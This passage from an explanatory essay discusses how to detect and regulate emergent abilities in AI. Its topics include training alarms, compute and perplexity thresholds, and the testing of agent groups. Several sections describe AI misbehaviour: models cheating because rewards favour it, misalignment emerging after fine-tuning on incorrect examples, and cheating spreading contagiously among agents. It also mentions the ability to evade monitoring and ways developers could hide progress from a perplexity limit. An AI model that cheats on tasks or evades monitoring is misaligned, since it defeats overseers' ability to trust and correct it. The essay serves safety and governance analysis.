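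Naming the parts takes a sentence, but estimating synergy can require a lot of data, because the amount needed grows with the number of joint states. Five agents with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint states. Riedl and Rosas also want authors to check their software on cases with known answers, such as exclusive-or. They present the list as questions rather than conditions, and ask authors to report any they can't answer.

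To claim emergence in the complexity-science sense, authors should also state the rule that their macro variable follows and measure how much small-scale detail improves the rule's predictions, because synergy does not show that a summary can replace the detail. For example, the company might have a formula that uses the current number of unfixed bugs to predict the number an hour from now. It would then have to check whether someone who also read the agents' messages could predict that number more accurately.

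### Internal variables as an alarm

If an ability depends on a few internal variables, a developer could track them during training and get a warning before the ability shows up in tests. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o is a promising candidate for such a variable. It became more active when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were incorrect, but misalignment showed up in tests only at 25% or more. A developer whose data contained 10% incorrect examples would have seen no misalignment in tests, so the warning would have looked like a false alarm.

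Two other signals did worse in the experiment by Rao and colleagues. An alarm based on the abrupt change in the parameters' direction would have gone off at the wrong time, and one based on a peak in the size of the training updates would have missed the misalignment.

Even a fairly accurate alarm would often be wrong if dangerous changes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training runs produce a dangerous ability, and an alarm detects 18 of them but also goes off in 49 (5%) of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, would be correct. That would be acceptable if each alarm led to a day of extra testing, but not if it led to abandoning an expensive model.

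To measure these error rates, researchers would have to choose the variable and the cutoff first, then test them on models they hadn't used to make that choice. They would also need to know what to track. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could define their progress measures only after they had worked out the algorithm the trained model used. Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient without such knowledge, but they can't tell from a change in it which ability is forming.

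Another approach is to measure how training affects behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. For example, suppose a model cheats in 10% of its attempts, and is rewarded 90% of the time when it cheats but only 45% of the time when it works honestly. Cheating then makes up 18% of the rewarded attempts, so training that reinforces those attempts will tend to increase cheating.

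The frequency of a trait is a macro variable, and a rule that predicted how it changes would be close to an effective theory of training. But developers can track only traits that someone has thought of, so this approach offers little protection against unfamiliar abilities.

### Computation thresholds

Some laws already regulate AI using a single large-scale quantity. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such a threshold is practical because developers know before training starts roughly how much computation they will use.

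Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these laws rest largely on the assumption that more pre-training is the route to more advanced abilities. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before they answer. A threshold based only on training computation misses gains from computation at run time.

Better training methods also reduce the computation a given ability requires. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic has said its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including training after pre-training, and that many used considerably less. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. A threshold of 10²⁶, the option Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023, could still miss some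 frontier models.

A lower threshold would cover more developers. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller companies and favour richer ones. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs.

### The proposal to use perplexity

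In November 2026, OpenAI suggested using perplexity to measure what training achieves rather than what goes into it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pre-training loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) called for perplexity to become a shared measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

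Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some of the losses OpenAI has measured on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

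*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. The acceleration is a good reason to track the loss, and it weakens Caputo's suggestion that pre-training might be hitting a wall. But someone who used the earlier trend to predict when models would reach a limit could have been wrong by years.

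Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them, loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

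The figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

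In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from 19 reasoning models with public parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's general capability from its release date and its perplexity before later training. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best public models improved.

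This is a rough test of closure, because the release date would not improve the prediction if perplexity captured everything that determines a model's capability. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The cap could slow progress by less if developers shifted their efforts to later training, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

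### Gaming the measure and storing up progress

Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens a probability of zero.

A developer would not need to go that far. Suppose a model gave the correct token a probability of 10⁻²⁰ at one position in every thousand, where it could otherwise have predicted the token well. Each of those tokens would have a loss of about 46, which would raise the average loss by 0.046. That would hide about two years of progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026.

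An auditor would probably notice such a crude trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They expect it to be harder to tell whether a company is cheating when it changes how it splits text into tokens, or trains a model to do something other than predict the next token.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company later broke the limit, or everyone agreed to relax it, abilities could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because a delay gives people more time. They would prefer a version that also restricts the build-up of unused methods.

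### Does either quantity predict danger?

Computation and loss both track broad progress. Lorica notes that falling loss has accompanied advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. But neither measure is enough to predict a particular dangerous ability. A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 alike, and a limit on computation would treat two models trained with the same amount alike, even if one had much better training data. Loss is also averaged over all the text a model predicts, so a new skill that matters for only a tiny share of that text can leave the average almost unchanged.

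Forecasting a dangerous ability would also require knowing about the model's later training, the tools it can use and its results on tests related to that ability. Loss and computation are both still useful for deciding which models to test first. Loss reflects better methods, while computation is easier to know in advance and to compare between companies. Kaplan points out that each company measures loss on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test set.

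Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would make it harder to exploit the weakness of any one measure, but companies would have to agree on more tests and give outsiders more access to check them.

### Testing groups of agents

A regulator that approved each agent separately could still approve a dangerous group, because an agent's behaviour may depend on what it sees others do. Suppose six other agents can see each agent's work, and seeing a cheat raises an observer's chance of cheating by 10 percentage points. Each cheat then leads to 0.6 more on average, those lead to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cheats, including the original.

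If seeing another agent cheat raises an agent's chance of cheating by 30 percentage points, each act of cheating leads to an average of 1.8 more, and cheating spreads until few agents are left to copy it. The threshold for this spread is about 17 points, where each act leads to one more. Agents above and below that threshold could behave identically when tested alone.

Testers could learn more from a single agent by showing it different numbers of cheating or honest colleagues. De Marzo and colleagues predicted how groups would behave from this kind of measurement, so a regulator with a good reduced description can avoid testing every possible group. But testers have to check the description on real groups, and it may fail when agents have memories, different roles or a coordinator.

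Full testing would be expensive. Three mixes of models, five group sizes and four communication patterns make 60 combinations, so running each 20 times would take 1,200 runs. An approval would also apply only to the conditions tested, but nobody controls a group's size or membership on the open internet, where agents from many companies can interact.

### The case against strictness

A dangerous ability need not be emergent in any strict sense. A model that had memorised instructions for making a poison would be dangerous even if it had no new internal organisation and nobody could describe it with a few macro variables. If a law applied only to abilities that were emergent in the complexity-science sense, a company could argue that its model was exempt because nobody had found those variables. Regulators would have to wait for a scientific explanation before they could act on abilities whose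 harm was already clear.

The measures are also too demanding and disputed for many practical uses. Different definitions of redundancy give different amounts of synergy for the same data, and a summary can satisfy the test of closure without any synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that information decomposition is demanding, and they see it mainly as a way to clarify what simpler measures capture, not as a replacement for them. A safety team with a week to decide whether to release a model would usually learn more from testing it for dangerous abilities.

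Some of the support for plainer words comes from people who hold a strict view of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues write that very few features of language models have much to do with emergence in any technical sense, and that "learning", "inference" and "compression" describe most of them adequately. For claims about surprising abilities, three other words would often be better:

| Word | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
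|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | The ability improves sharply over a small increase in scale | Results from many model sizes, with several runs at each |
| Unforeseen | People did not expect the ability when it appeared | Forecasts from before the model was tested |
| Untrained | Developers did not train the model for the ability | The training data and the rules for rewards |

Each of these claims can be true when the others are false. An ability can improve abruptly at a point that someone predicted, or gradually while nobody is measuring it. A journalist who had called PaLM's Bengali "untrained" rather than "emergent" would have known to check the training data.

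None of the three plainer words describes what researchers found in Othello-GPT, where an internal representation of the board that nobody programmed summarises a long list of moves and largely determines the model's next prediction. "Emergent" is useful for a finding like that if the researchers name the variables and show how well those variables predict the model's behaviour.
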